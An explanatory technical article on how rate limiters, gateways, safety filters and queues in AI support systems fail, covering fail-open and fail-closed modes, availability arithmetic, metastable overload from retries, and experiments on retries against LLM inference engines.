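# When a rate limiter, filter or broker in an AI system fails or is withdrawn

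## What sits between the parts of an AI system, and how can it disappear?

Many AI products that look like a single program are chains of separate services. When a customer types a question into a support chat, other components may count it against a limit, choose which company's model will answer, and screen the text for abuse or personal data before it reaches a language model. Engineers call these components middleware, a term for services that pass, check, limit or route what other parts of a system send each other. The parts on either side depend on middleware, so losing it can overload them, block them or leave them with wrong information. A failure that spreads from part to part in this way is a cascading failure.

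In an invented example, a support assistant for an online shop receives 20 requests a second. Of these, 0.3%, or about one every 17 seconds, break the shop's policy, for example by trying to get another customer's address. The assistant has six parts in series: a rate limiter, a gateway, an input filter that an outside vendor runs, a language model, an output filter, and a queue that hands tasks to two worker agents. These agents are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step jobs.

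### One request through the six parts

A customer asks to return a pair of shoes. The message first reaches the rate limiter, a component that refuses or delays requests above a set rate. The model can serve 40 calls a second, twice the usual load, and the limiter keeps surges from exceeding that. Everything downstream relies on the limiter to cap the rate of requests. Model providers also run limiters, and applications often hit them. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on monitoring data from more than a thousand of the software company's customers, found that 5% of model calls failed in February 2026 and that exceeded rate limits caused 60% of those failures. In March, 2% failed, almost a third of them because of rate limits.

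The next part is the gateway, the middleware through which an application reaches one or more model providers. It usually handles keys, routing, retries and some limits of its own. The assistant relies on it to reach a model, and if one provider is down, the gateway can try another. However, *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of what happens to conversations when gateways switch providers, points out that existing gateways ensure that some response comes back, but not that it is informed by the earlier dialogue.

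The input filter is a safety filter, or guardrail, which is a classifier or rule set that checks a model's input or output and can block it. Here the gateway sends each message to the vendor's servers and waits for a verdict. The model behind the filter relies on receiving checked content, but the filter can miss things. PayPal runs a filter for personal and payment data inside its own gateway, and Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) write in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* that it reduces exposure but is not guaranteed to stop every sensitive value from getting out.

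The model then writes a reply, which the output filter checks, and a task to issue a return label and a refund. The task goes to a message broker, a service that stores messages from one component and delivers them to another, usually through a queue. The assistant then moves on to the next customer, so it relies on the broker for delivery. Sasidharan and colleagues describe how a queue failed at PayPal. The company's gateway first put its usage records into an in-memory queue, which lost records without any alarm when it filled up, when retries ran out, when a server shut down, and when a client disconnected early. PayPal's engineers moved the records to the log that the proxy writes for every request, which cut the possible loss to a few seconds' worth of records.

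### Why teams add these layers, and why many buy them

Without a gateway, every application talks to every model vendor directly. That works for one team and one model. At PayPal's size, it left long-lived vendor keys scattered across applications, tied each application to one vendor's message format, and gave nobody a single place to cap spending or apply the same data rules everywhere. Sobolik adds in *Efficient multi-provider agent environments with AI gateways* that each team also writes its own retry and fallback logic, so the same reliability bugs recur in different places. (Sobolik writes for Datadog, which sells monitoring for gateways.) These problems grow with the number of models, and more than 70% of the organisations in Datadog's data now use three or more.

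Building a layer is expensive, which is the main reason to buy one. Sasidharan and colleagues at PayPal first tried an off-the-shelf proxy. It handled basic routing but did not then support live voice traffic, permissions tied to a person's identity, or budgets enforceable per user and per department. So PayPal built its own, with roughly 45,000 lines of Go and 7,000 of Rust, not counting tests. In a benchmark with a simulated model provider, it added a median of 4 milliseconds to a request. A business with one support assistant won't write that much code. It can run an open-source gateway such as LiteLLM on its own servers, or pay for a managed one such as OpenRouter or Portkey, which also handles the dealings with model providers. The case for buying is stronger still for filters, because a good one needs a trained detection model and someone to keep it current.

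Each layer can also break. Sobolik concedes that a gateway adds a network hop and operating work, and that a small organisation with a few models may do as well with a shared code library. Manuja (2026), an engineer at the communications company Twilio, argues in the talk *Productionizing LLM Gateways* that one gateway for a whole company can become a single point of failure. Manuja adds that companies usually want central rules from a gateway, and they can have those while running many separate gateways.

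### Four ways of disappearing

A layer can stop, it can slow down or hang, it can answer wrongly, or its vendor can withdraw it. The first three are long-established categories. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) distinguishes failures of timing from failures of content, and defines a halt as the case where service ceases altogether. It separately classifies failures by whether anything signals them to the user. For the component that has to react, whether a failure is signalled often matters more than what kind of failure it is.

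**The part stops working.** On 18 November 2025, a database change at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, roughly doubled the size of a file that its bot-detection software reads. This pushed the file past the software's fixed limit of 200 entries. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains that the company's newer proxy crashed on the file and returned 5xx errors, the family of web codes for a fault on the server's side. The calling program receives such an error within milliseconds and can then retry, go elsewhere or show the customer an apology. Lecture notes from UNSW, the Australian university, distinguish this kind of fail-stop server, whose clients can detect that it has halted, from a fail-silent one, which just looks slow to its clients.

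**It slows or hangs.** Manuja reports that the same prompt to a reasoning model can take from 2 to 60 seconds, and names missing timeouts, the limits on how long a caller waits, as the top cause of silent outages. Without a timeout, the gateway gets no error and keeps counting the request as in progress. Suppose the assistant's input filter starts to take 30 seconds per message. At 20 requests a second, 600 customers' messages are soon waiting, each holding memory and a network connection in the gateway. With a timeout, the gateway does get an error, but many callers then resend the request, which adds to the slow filter's load. These retries can keep the filter overloaded after the original cause has gone.

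**It answers wrongly.** Cloudflare's older proxy read the same oversized file without crashing, but it gave every visitor a bot score of zero and reported no error. Customers whose rules blocked bots turned away large numbers of real people, while customers who did not use the score noticed nothing. A fault that produces normal-looking responses, and so raises no alarm, is generally called a silent failure. (Avižienis et al. use the same phrase for a component that sends nothing at all.) Pandey and Singh (2026) describe a silent failure from their own testing in *FailureAtlas*, a catalogue of gateway faults. Their gateway kept conversation histories in a shared store and mixed them up under load, so the backup model received fragments of other people's conversations. With 5 sessions at once, almost every conversation survived a switch of provider intact; with 100, about 28% did. Every reply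 carried the web code for success. Because the fault occurred in a test system and the catalogue has only five entries, it shows how such a failure works but provides little evidence of how common it is.

A wrong answer can also be easy to notice. The same catalogue includes a rate limiter in LiteLLM that added one to a counter when a request began and, after certain provider errors, never subtracted it. The counter rose to the limit and stayed there. From then on the limiter refused every request on that key, even with no requests in progress. A well-behaved caller responds to such a refusal by waiting for capacity to free up, but waiting could not help here because the capacity was already free.

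**Its vendor withdraws it.** Protect AI made LLM Guard, a free toolkit of more than 35 scanners for things like prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) and leaked secrets. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, development slowed, and the repository was archived in July 2026, according to Ben, who writes for Grepture, a competitor with an interest in the story. Teams run the toolkit themselves, so installed copies still return the same verdicts after the archiving, but nobody is updating the scanners. A hosted filter would stop responding if its vendor withdrew it, and the gateway would treat that as an ordinary outage and keep trying. For Avižienis et al., an outage lasts until someone restores the service, but nobody will do that after a vendor exit, so the only useful response is to replace the part.

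### Fail open, fail closed, fail stale

Somebody has to decide what the assistant does with a message when the input filter gives no verdict, because otherwise the code will still handle the message, but in a way nobody chose.

A system fails open if it lets requests through without the missing component, and fails closed if it refuses the requests that component would have handled. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017), an article by Google engineers, illustrates both with doors. A building's exit opens without a badge check during a power cut, while a bank vault stays shut if its badge reader cannot reach the database. The assistant receives 72,000 messages in an hour, about 216 of which break policy. If its input filter fails open for that hour, all 72,000 reach the model unscreened, and the output filter is the only remaining check. If the input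 filter fails closed, the assistant turns away all 72,000, including some 71,800 harmless ones.

A system fails stale when it cannot use new data or configuration and continues with the last version known to work. For example, if the filter vendor ships a new rule file that its software cannot read, a filter that fails stale keeps using the previous rules and misses whatever the new ones were meant to catch. Failing stale does not help the assistant if the vendor's servers are unreachable, unless the shop keeps its own copy of the rules or of recent verdicts.

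A system can combine these modes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, a 2026 account of the repairs after its outages, describes bot detection that uses the old file if the new one is unreadable and lets traffic through if the old one is missing too. Treynor and colleagues describe a system that serves stored data until the data is too old, then fails closed. In PayPal's gateway, access control and data protection fail closed, the service that collects metrics fails open, and a policy update that will not load leaves the previous policy in force. The right mode for each layer depends on the harm that each mode could cause there.

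All three modes take effect only after an error or an expired timeout. A filter that wrongly approves everything produces neither, so the assistant behaves as if the filter had failed open, even if the owners set it to fail closed.

### What six parts do to uptime

If a system works only when all its parts work, and the parts fail independently, its availability is the product of theirs. *Availability with dependencies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the formula as A = α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ, where each α is the share of time one part is up. With six parts, each up 99.9% of the time, the system's availability is 0.999⁶, or about 99.4%.

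| Arrangement | Availability | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| One part at 99.9% | 99.90% | 8.8 hours |
| Six parts at 99.9%, all needed | 99.40% | 52.4 hours |
| The same, but the product can run without the input filter | 99.50% | 43.7 hours |
| Six parts at 99.99%, all needed | 99.94% | 5.3 hours |

The last row follows a rule of thumb at Google that each critical dependency should offer one more nine of availability than the service that relies on it. Treynor and colleagues call this the "rule of the extra 9". AWS warns that multiplying availabilities gives only a rough order of magnitude, because the published figures are estimates that suppliers often beat.

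The sum assumes that parts fail independently, but real parts share networks, cloud regions and login systems. When Cloudflare's core proxy failed, its storage service and login product also went down because both relied on the proxy. For a chain in series, such overlap reduces total downtime. If all six parts went down during the same nine hours, the assistant would lose nine hours instead of 52. As long as every part meets its 99.9%, independent failures give very nearly the worst total. Overlap makes backups less effective, however. Three copies of a store at 99.9% would give nine nines if they failed independently, but Treynor and colleagues note that in practice the correlation is never zero and the real figure is nowhere near that. One part's failure can also reduce another's availability below 99.9%. The model's figure presumably depended on a working limiter. If the limiter is removed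 during a surge, the model may go down as well, and the total can then exceed 52 hours.

The other assumption is that the assistant needs every part. AWS separates hard dependencies, without which a product cannot function, from soft ones, whose absence it can tolerate for a time. An input filter that fails open is a soft dependency, as in the third row, where the assistant gains almost nine hours of uptime a year but answers unscreened messages during those hours. The queue is a soft dependency for a customer who only wants to know the opening hours, but a hard one for a customer who wants a refund. The assistant also needs things that the list of six leaves out, such as the shop's order database and the internet's address system. Finally, the formula counts only whether parts respond, so a filter that approves everything it receives still counts as up.

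## How does losing a rate limiter turn a short surge into a lasting outage?

If the rate limiter stops working during a surge, the model can keep failing to serve nearly every customer long after traffic returns to normal, even though nothing in the model itself has broken.

### Queues, deadlines and Little's law

A server that receives calls faster than it can answer them usually queues the extra ones and answers them in order of arrival. This works for short bursts. If 60 calls reach the assistant's model in one second, it answers 40 and has caught up a second later, though the queued calls take longer to answer. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's book on running reliable services, describes a server whose queue holds ten requests for each thread (a thread handles one request at a time). Each request takes 100 milliseconds to handle, but one that joins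 a full queue takes 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting.

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of waiting lines, connects the quantities:

L = λW

Here L is the average number of calls in the system, λ is the rate at which they arrive, and W is the average time each one spends there. Over T seconds, λT calls arrive and spend an average of W seconds each in the system, for a total of λTW call-seconds. Dividing by T gives an average of λW calls present at once. The law holds for any pattern of arrivals, as long as the system is not steadily filling up. It explains the 600 messages stuck behind the slow input filter, because 20 arrived each second and each took 30 seconds to get through.

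The law also explains why callers need deadlines, or timeouts. In another of Google's examples, a service has 1,000 threads and receives 1,000 requests a second that take 0.1 seconds each, so about 100 threads are busy. Then a fault stops 5% of the requests from ever finishing. With a deadline of 100 seconds, those 50 requests a second need 5,000 threads, but the service has only 1,000. It can now handle only 19.6% of its traffic, so about 80% of requests fail because of a fault that affects 5% of them. A very short deadline is also harmful, because it makes slow but legitimate requests fail every time.

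Backpressure is a signal from an overloaded component that makes its callers send fewer requests, such as an error code meaning "overloaded, do not retry". A rate limiter also limits load, but more crudely, because its limit stays the same regardless of the model's state. Without either, callers learn of the overload only when their requests time out, and their retries then add to it.

### A minute without the limiter

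Suppose the limiter crashes, the gateway fails open, and a sale brings in 100 calls a second for 60 seconds. A working limiter would have passed 40 calls a second and quickly refused the other 60, for a total of 3,600 refusals. Without it, all 6,000 calls reach the model, which can handle only 40 a second, so 3,600 are still queued when the surge ends. A call that joins the queue at that point waits 3,600 ÷ 40 = 90 seconds.

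The callers give up after 30 seconds. The model answers 40 calls a second, so waits pass that limit once the queue holds 1,200 calls, 20 seconds into the surge. By the end of the minute, the call at the front of the queue has already waited 36 seconds and the ones behind it will wait longer, so every queued call times out. The model still answers them because it receives no signal that the callers have given up.

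If nobody retries, the outage ends by itself. Traffic falls back to 20 calls a second while the model still answers 40, so the queue empties in 3,600 ÷ 20 = 180 seconds. New calls begin to succeed after 120 seconds, when the queue is down to 1,200. By then 6,400 calls have timed out, compared with the 3,600 that a working limiter would have refused. For 160 seconds the model runs at full speed, but its goodput, the rate at which it finishes useful work in time, is zero. AWS takes "in time" to mean within the client's timeout.

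Suppose each caller can make up to four attempts and sends a new one whenever 30 seconds pass without an answer. The first retries then arrive 50 seconds after the surge began, while it is still under way.

| Time since the surge began | Queue without retries | Queue with up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 3,600 | 4,600 |
| 90 seconds | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| 150 seconds | 1,800 | 15,600 |
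| 240 seconds | 0 | 19,200 |

From 150 seconds on, arrivals settle at 80 a second, of which 20 are new requests and 60 are retries. The model can serve only 40 a second, so the queue grows by 40 calls a second and never clears.

Every real server's queue is limited, but the limit helps only if it is low enough. With room for 2,000 calls, each call that gets in still waits 50 seconds and times out. With room for 600, the wait is 15 seconds and the answers arrive in time. For fairly steady traffic, Google recommends a queue no longer than half the number of threads, and its Gmail servers often have no queue.

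### When the overload sustains itself

Write λ for the rate of new requests, n for the number of attempts a caller makes, and μ for the model's capacity. If every attempt times out, each request turns into n calls, and the queue cannot drain when

nλ > μ

With four attempts per request and a capacity of 40 requests a second, the queue grows at any base load over 10 a second. The assistant's normal load is 20. Even with two attempts per request, the total load would equal capacity, and the queue would neither grow nor shrink.

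The condition for when the overload can last is based on the assumption that all the attempts fail. A surge of less than 20 seconds would not cause any timeouts, so there would be no retries and the assistant would just be slow for about a minute.

The overload also depends on wasted work. If every answer went to a caller who was still waiting for it, each answer would settle one request and end its retries. The model would settle 40 requests a second while 20 new ones came in, so the number outstanding would fall by 20 a second, however many times callers had resent each one. More generally, if a fraction f of the model's work is useful, the model catches up when fμ > λ. For the assistant, this means more than half of the model's work must be useful, but in the example none of it is.

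A server can waste work on answers that arrive after the caller has stopped waiting or that duplicate one the caller already has. Rejecting a request also takes work. In an example from Google, a server with a limit of 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100 new ones each second and rejects the excess, which comes back a second later as retries. The number of failing requests climbs from 100 a second to 200, then 300. If traffic later drops to 9,000 requests a second, the server recovers if rejections take little work. If it spends a lot of effort on requests that it ends up failing, the retries alone can keep it overloaded.

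A server can therefore recover by refusing work that it can't finish before the caller gives up. Google advises checking, before each stage of a job, whether enough time remains to finish it, and passing the remaining time on to the next service. If a caller allows 10 seconds and the first service uses 8 of them, the second should get a deadline of 2 seconds. With a fresh 20-second deadline, it would keep working after the caller had given up. A queue that discards only expired calls will still send the model calls with a second left, which may be too little time to finish them. The server can also answer the newest calls first. The assistant gets 20 new calls a second and can handle 40, so new customers would get answers at once, even if older calls were still waiting.

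Restoring the limiter does not clear the queue. At its usual setting, it passes 40 calls a second, as many as the model answers. If it returns at the 150-second mark, the queue stays at 15,600 calls, and each new call waits six and a half minutes. Google notes that rate limits often don't take a service's health into account and so may not stop a failure that has already begun. The shop's engineers have to discard the queue or temporarily lower the limit. With the limit at 10 calls a second, the queue would take almost nine minutes to empty.

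These calculations treat all calls as alike. Google's *Handling Overload* warns that requests can differ greatly in the resources they need, so a capacity given in requests per second can mislead. A model that serves 40 short questions a second may serve far fewer long ones, which lowers the safe load.

### Retries at several layers

The factor of four applies only if one layer retries. The customer's browser may resend the message, the gateway may retry the call, and the software library the gateway uses to reach the model may also retry. In Google's example, three layers sit above a database. If each layer makes four attempts, one user action can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a chain of five services with three tries each, which multiplies the load by 3⁵ = 243.

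With 64 attempts per request, the assistant's 20 requests a second could become 1,280 calls a second, and its maximum safe load would drop from 10 requests a second to about 0.6. The 64 attempts are a maximum, because the gateway can cancel its remaining attempts if it is notified that the browser has given up. But many systems do not pass cancellations down the chain, so the lower layers keep retrying after the browser has stopped waiting.

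AWS calls retries "selfish" because a client that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own chances. This does little harm to other clients when failures are rare, but when overload causes the failures, every client retries at once. AWS recommends retrying at a single layer, and its client libraries now limit retries with a quota that refills when calls succeed, according to AWS's *Retry behavior*. An application that uses such a client would amplify its load by less than the worst case.

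### If the limiter fails closed

A limiter that fails closed protects the model from overload, but in the 60-second surge it turns away all 6,000 calls, not just the 3,600 above capacity, while the model is idle. The waiting requests build up among the callers instead of in front of the model, and they cause difficulty when the limiter returns.

Suppose the limiter is out for five minutes while ordinary traffic arrives at 20 requests a second, and callers hold on to their requests. By the end, 6,000 requests are outstanding. If all the callers follow the same retry schedule, they retry in waves. AWS has found that backing off often helps less than expected for this reason, and adds jitter, a random delay that spreads the retries out. The restored limiter lets through 40 calls a second, of which 20 are needed for new requests. The other 20 clear the held requests in another 300 seconds, so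 catching up takes as long as the outage did. In a support chat, many of these customers will have left by then, and answering them is again wasted work.

The limiter itself may be unable to restart under load. Google describes a service that ran well at 10,000 requests a second and began to crash at 11,000. Cutting traffic to 9,000 would almost certainly not stop the crashes, because only a few servers are healthy at any moment, and each one that restarts is overloaded and crashes again. If a tenth of the servers are healthy, traffic has to drop to about 1,000 requests a second before the rest can recover. A limiter that runs on several machines could get stuck in the same way, and because it fails closed, the assistant would be unavailable until the limiter recovered.

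### The theory of metastable failure

Bronson and colleagues named the general pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), drawing on failures at Facebook. A metastable failure is a degraded state that sustains itself after the event that caused it has ended. In their framework, a system is stable if it recovers from any temporary overload by itself. It is vulnerable if it can handle its normal load but a large enough shock could push it into metastable failure. The shock, called the trigger, sets off a sustaining effect, such as retries. In the assistant's case, the trigger is the surge through the missing limiter, and the sustaining effect continues after the surge ends.

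Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because control engineering, health care and operations research have long dealt with problems of this kind. The criticism seems fair, but it does not weaken the framework. The paper leaves open how to build systems that resist metastable failures nobody has seen yet.

Running a system in a vulnerable state is often the economical choice. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache (a store of recent answers) that handles 90% of requests, the service can take 3,000 a second, and it works well until the cache fails. To be stable with four attempts per request, the shop would need a model that can serve more than 80 calls a second, although its normal load is 20.

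Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations by reviewing hundreds of public incident reports and an inside account from Twitter. They attribute at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade to such failures. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures. Engineers' mistakes, such as faulty configuration, and undetected bugs triggered about 45%, and load spikes about 35%; many incidents had more than one trigger. Outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. The reports often lacked detail, so the classification rests partly on judgement, and they mark several cases as only plausible. The study covers only incidents bad enough for a public report, so it can't be used to estimate how often vulnerable systems fail.

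The study turns the arithmetic of the example into a theorem. A system can never suffer a metastable failure if its normal load stays below

C_stable = C_norm ÷ (w_L × w_C)

where C_norm is its normal capacity, w_L is the most by which the sustaining effect can multiply the load, and w_C is the most by which it can divide the capacity. With a capacity of 40, four attempts, and no loss of capacity, this gives the same 10 requests a second. The second factor matters when overload also makes a server slower. At Twitter, a load test on a busy day lengthened the queues in a core service, the queued jobs filled its memory, and the software that reclaims memory took up more of the processor's time. Jobs slowed down and the queues grew further. Engineers cut the load three times, but the success rate stayed below target until the service restarted. If overload halved the capacity of the shop's model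 as well, its safe load would be 5.

The theorem also gives operators a load to aim for during recovery. Charapko (2024), who co-wrote the study, gives the example of a system that can serve 1,000 requests a second, has a normal load of 750, and is stable only below 500. Once it has failed, returning the load to 750 doesn't restore it, and operators have to keep the load below 500 for a time. In over half of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied, operators recovered by cutting load directly. They didn't know the threshold, so they had to guess how far to cut, and some ended up restarting servers.

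### Predicting it in advance

The theorem gives a safe region but does not describe how a system outside it will behave. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) calculates this with a continuous-time Markov chain, which moves at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state records how many calls are at the server and how many have failed and are waiting to be retried. The paper uses the rates of arrival, service, timeout and retry to calculate the most likely next move from each state, and draws these moves as a field of arrows.

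The main example is a server that can handle 10 requests a second and receives 9.5, with a deadline of 9 seconds and three retries. In a simulation, 200 seconds of doubled traffic filled its queue of about 100 calls, and the queue was still full 600 seconds after traffic had returned to normal. Without retries, the same model has no metastable state, and its queue drains or grows depending on whether arrivals are slower or faster than service. With retries, the queue tends to empty when it holds fewer than about 65 calls and to fill when it holds more. Metastability appears in full for queues longer than about 90 calls. Little's law suggests why, since at 10 calls a second the average wait reaches the 9-second deadline when 90 calls are queued.

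Cutting new traffic from 9.5 to 8 requests a second allowed a quick recovery, although the theorem of Huang and colleagues guarantees that this server is safe only below 2.5. Both results can be right because the theorem covers the worst case, in which every attempt fails. Here the full queue meant a wait of about 10 seconds against a deadline of 9, so a small drop in traffic probably let many calls finish in time. The shop's queue of 15,600 is much too long for its wait to be that close to the deadline. How far an operator must cut traffic to recover therefore depends heavily on the length of the queue.

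Alvaro and colleagues also estimate how long recovery takes. They prove that in their model a full queue always drains eventually, though this can take a very long time. In an example with two servers in series, requests came in at 0.5 a second, less than a fifth of what the second server could handle. They still estimated that the system would take ten million seconds, or almost four months, to settle into its long-run behaviour. These predictions have mostly been tested against simulations, and the researchers first had to adjust the model's constants to fit the simulator. They report that at a large cloud company, models of three or fewer servers reproduced many problems within hours, which used to take weeks. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, combines such models with simulators and service emulators, so that engineers can use the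 fast models to decide what to test with the slower methods.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the emphasis on overload misses the cause. The paper gives each component a number, its potential, which is zero when the component is in a good state and which the component's own actions never raise. A server's potential could be the number of queued calls beyond what it can serve in one step, and a retrying client's could be the number of unanswered requests above the usual level. A metastable fault is a cycle in which each component, while trying to recover, can raise the next one's potential or keep it from falling. The paper proves that every metastable failure requires such a cycle, but a system with the fault may still recover if the helpful actions come first.

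In their version of the retry problem, a server can handle 35 requests per time step, receives 30, and gets a retry for any request unanswered after four steps. A long enough surge leaves it answering retries of requests it has already dealt with. The standard response is to cut the load, but two changes to the order of work prevent the failure without turning any customers away. The client can wait longer after each failed attempt, or the server can put original requests ahead of retries, which avoids the extra delay. The shop's model would recover for the same reason if it answered the newest calls first.

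The 2026 theory also covers failures that do not look like overload. At a large gaming platform, a manager program kept a minimum number of machines active. If a machine stopped sending status signals, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. After some machines crashed, the others became too busy to send their signals. The manager put them to sleep at once, but their replacements took time to wake, and by then so few machines were active that the replacements were overloaded too. The number of active machines kept rising and falling long after the crashed ones had recovered. Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that delays each sleep command until the pending replacements are awake. They proved, for a simplified model with assumed limits on how long machines take to wake, that this manager recovers from any temporary wave of crashes. They call their method a modest first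 step towards production software. Gateways can contain a similar loop. Google warns that when a load balancer avoids servers that have returned errors, the remaining servers get more traffic and may start returning errors as well.

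## Are language models and agents more prone to lasting overload than ordinary web services?

Language models are probably more prone to lasting overload than ordinary web services, and agents are probably more prone to it than chatbots that answer single questions. Retries can keep a language model server overloaded, as they can any other server. Agents can also cause lasting overload without retries, when the server loses a cache it depends on and stays too busy to rebuild it. Nobody has tested a model and a web service under the same surge of requests, so the comparison relies on separate experiments.

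Ordinary web services can also stay overloaded after a brief fault. Huang and colleagues ran a replicated database whose clients waited 3 seconds for an answer and then retried up to four times. A fault that took away 80% of the main server's processor time for ten seconds cut goodput by about 90%, and the database did not recover during the 500-second test. It did recover when the fault took 78% of processor time or lasted nine seconds.

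### What a call to a model costs

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called an inference engine runs the model on a graphics processor (GPU) and handles each call in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. A call takes seconds or minutes, while the web requests in Google's examples take a tenth of a second.

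Agents make many such calls for one task. To process a refund, one of the shop's worker agents might look up the order, check the returns policy and then issue a label. After each step it resends the entire conversation to the model, with the latest result added at the end. The engine can skip reprocessing the old part if it still holds the intermediate results from last time. It keeps these in a store called the prefix cache, which makes agents affordable to run.

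*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median call read about 119,000 prompt tokens from the cache, added 875 new ones and generated 214 output tokens. Providers charge roughly a tenth as much for cached tokens as for fresh ones. If the median call missed the cache completely, the engine would process about 137 times as many prompt tokens. The cache supplied 95.7% of all prompt tokens, but misses still caused far more processing than new text did.

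The cache shares the GPU's limited memory with calls in progress. When memory fills up, the engine usually discards whatever it has used least recently. Agents use a lot of memory because a session's history stays useful while the agent waits for a tool or a person. In day-long records from three deployed agent products, *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that sessions spent far more time idle, with their state retained, than executing.

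Timeouts are a common problem in production. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied severe incidents in Microsoft's model services. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, and about 40% of those were timeouts. These figures don't measure how many incidents outlasted their causes.

### Retries against an overloaded model

When a caller gives up on a long call, the engine may keep working on it for minutes. The natural remedy is cancellation, where the engine drops the call when the caller's disconnection reaches it. In November 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* on vLLM, a widely used open-source engine. They did 137 runs on one H100 GPU with three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B.

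In each run, calls first arrived at 0.6 times the model's capacity. The rate then rose to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds and returned to 0.6 times for 12 minutes. For Qwen2.5-7B, capacity was about 2.8 calls a second. Prompts averaged 12,000 tokens. Clients gave up after 120 seconds and, in the runs with retries, tried up to three more times. Zhang and Wang counted a call as answered if the full response arrived within 14 minutes of the call's planned start. They counted the service as recovered once it answered at least 98% of new calls within 120 seconds for two minutes in a row, with almost nothing left in the queue.

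The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Clients retry? | Engine drops abandoned calls? | Calls after the surge that got an answer | Recovery time after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72–75% | 8–9 minutes |
| No | Yes | 89–91% | 6 minutes |
| Yes | No | 0% | Not within 12 minutes |
| Yes | Yes | 13–15% | Not within 12 minutes |

The other two models behaved similarly. With retries and cancellation both on, they answered 28–38% of the later calls and did not recover either.

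The failure without cancellation follows from the arithmetic in the previous section, since four attempts at 0.6 of capacity make a load of 2.4 times capacity. The surge also left 1.7 × 107 = 182 seconds of work in the queue, well over the 120-second deadline, which was enough to cause timeouts. After a surge to 1.5 times capacity, which left 54 seconds of work, all three models recovered despite retries. After a surge to twice capacity, which left 107 seconds of work, close to the deadline, two of the three recovered. Each of those results comes from a single run, so the exact boundary is uncertain.

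### Why cancellation did not help

Retries kept failing because they joined the back of a long queue. A client that gave up sent its call again within three seconds, and by Little's law the queue was long enough to make the new attempt wait almost exactly 120 seconds. Retries therefore reached the front just as their deadlines arrived, and those that ran at all typically started with less than half a second left. The engine began to process the prompt, the client disconnected, the engine dropped the call, and the client sent it again. Slow delivery of cancellations was not the cause, since the engine received every recorded cancellation within half a second.

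Between two and twelve minutes after the surge, the engine was busy throughout but completed calls at less than 1% of its capacity. In the detailed traces, which cover only Qwen2.5-7B, calls that the engine later dropped took up 79–85% of all the prompt tokens it processed. Some of this work could not be stopped, because an engine sends tokens to the GPU in large batches and can't recall a batch once it has sent it. At the default batch size, about half of the wasted tokens were in such batches. Smaller batches cut that share to about a quarter and raised the share of later calls that were answered from around 15% to 21–24%, but service still did not recover.

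The prefix cache did not make retries take less computation than first attempts. Retries reused only the cached work for the 2,000 tokens that began every prompt in the test, because the engine no longer had the rest of the earlier attempt's work by the time a retry ran.

vLLM's standard prompt-token counter includes a prompt only when the first word of the answer appears, so it left out between a third and a half of the prompt work in these runs. An operator watching this counter could easily misjudge the load, and software that uses it to decide when to add servers would underestimate it.

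### Which calls each remedy saves

Zhang and Wang also tested three established ways to control retries. A retry budget caps retries at a share of first attempts, here 10% over the last minute. When new calls use 0.6 of capacity, this keeps the total load at about 0.66. Request coalescing joins a retry to the work already under way for the same call, so the engine does the work once and the retry receives the result. With a queue cap, the engine or a proxy in front of it refuses or holds back calls beyond a set number.

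All three can restore service, but they differ in what happens to the customers who called during the surge:

| Control, on Qwen2.5-7B | Recovery within 12 minutes? | Calls from the surge that got an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | Yes | 51–54% |
| Coalescing | Yes | 100% |
| Engine accepts at most 100 calls | Yes | 41% |
| Proxy passes on at most 100 calls, newest first, with cancellation | Yes | 93–94% |

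The budget protected later callers but did not help those caught in the surge. With coalescing, every caller got an answer, but nearly half of the surge calls took more than 120 seconds. The engine's cap brought the fastest recovery, but 477 calls failed in each run, almost all of them from the surge. A looser cap of 338 calls, about two minutes' worth of work, restored service in only half of the runs. Recovery also depended on the order in which calls were served. With the same cap of 100 in the proxy, service did not recover when the proxy sent the oldest calls first, even when it also refused calls it expected to miss their deadlines.

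Cancellation interferes with coalescing if the engine drops a call as soon as the client leaves, because the retry then has no running call to join. Service did not recover in the runs that combined the two. Waiting ten seconds before dropping the call solved this, because every client returned within three seconds. No client left for good in the runs with the delay, so the proxy never had to cancel a call, and the clean-up remains untested.

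With cancellation on, the retry budget answered 99% of the calls made from two minutes after the surge onward within 120 seconds. Coalescing with delayed cancellation answered 89% of them in that time and the rest late, so every call got an answer. Coalescing suits the shop's worker agents, which can't finish a refund without the model's answer. A customer in the chat has probably left after several minutes, so a retry budget suits that traffic better.

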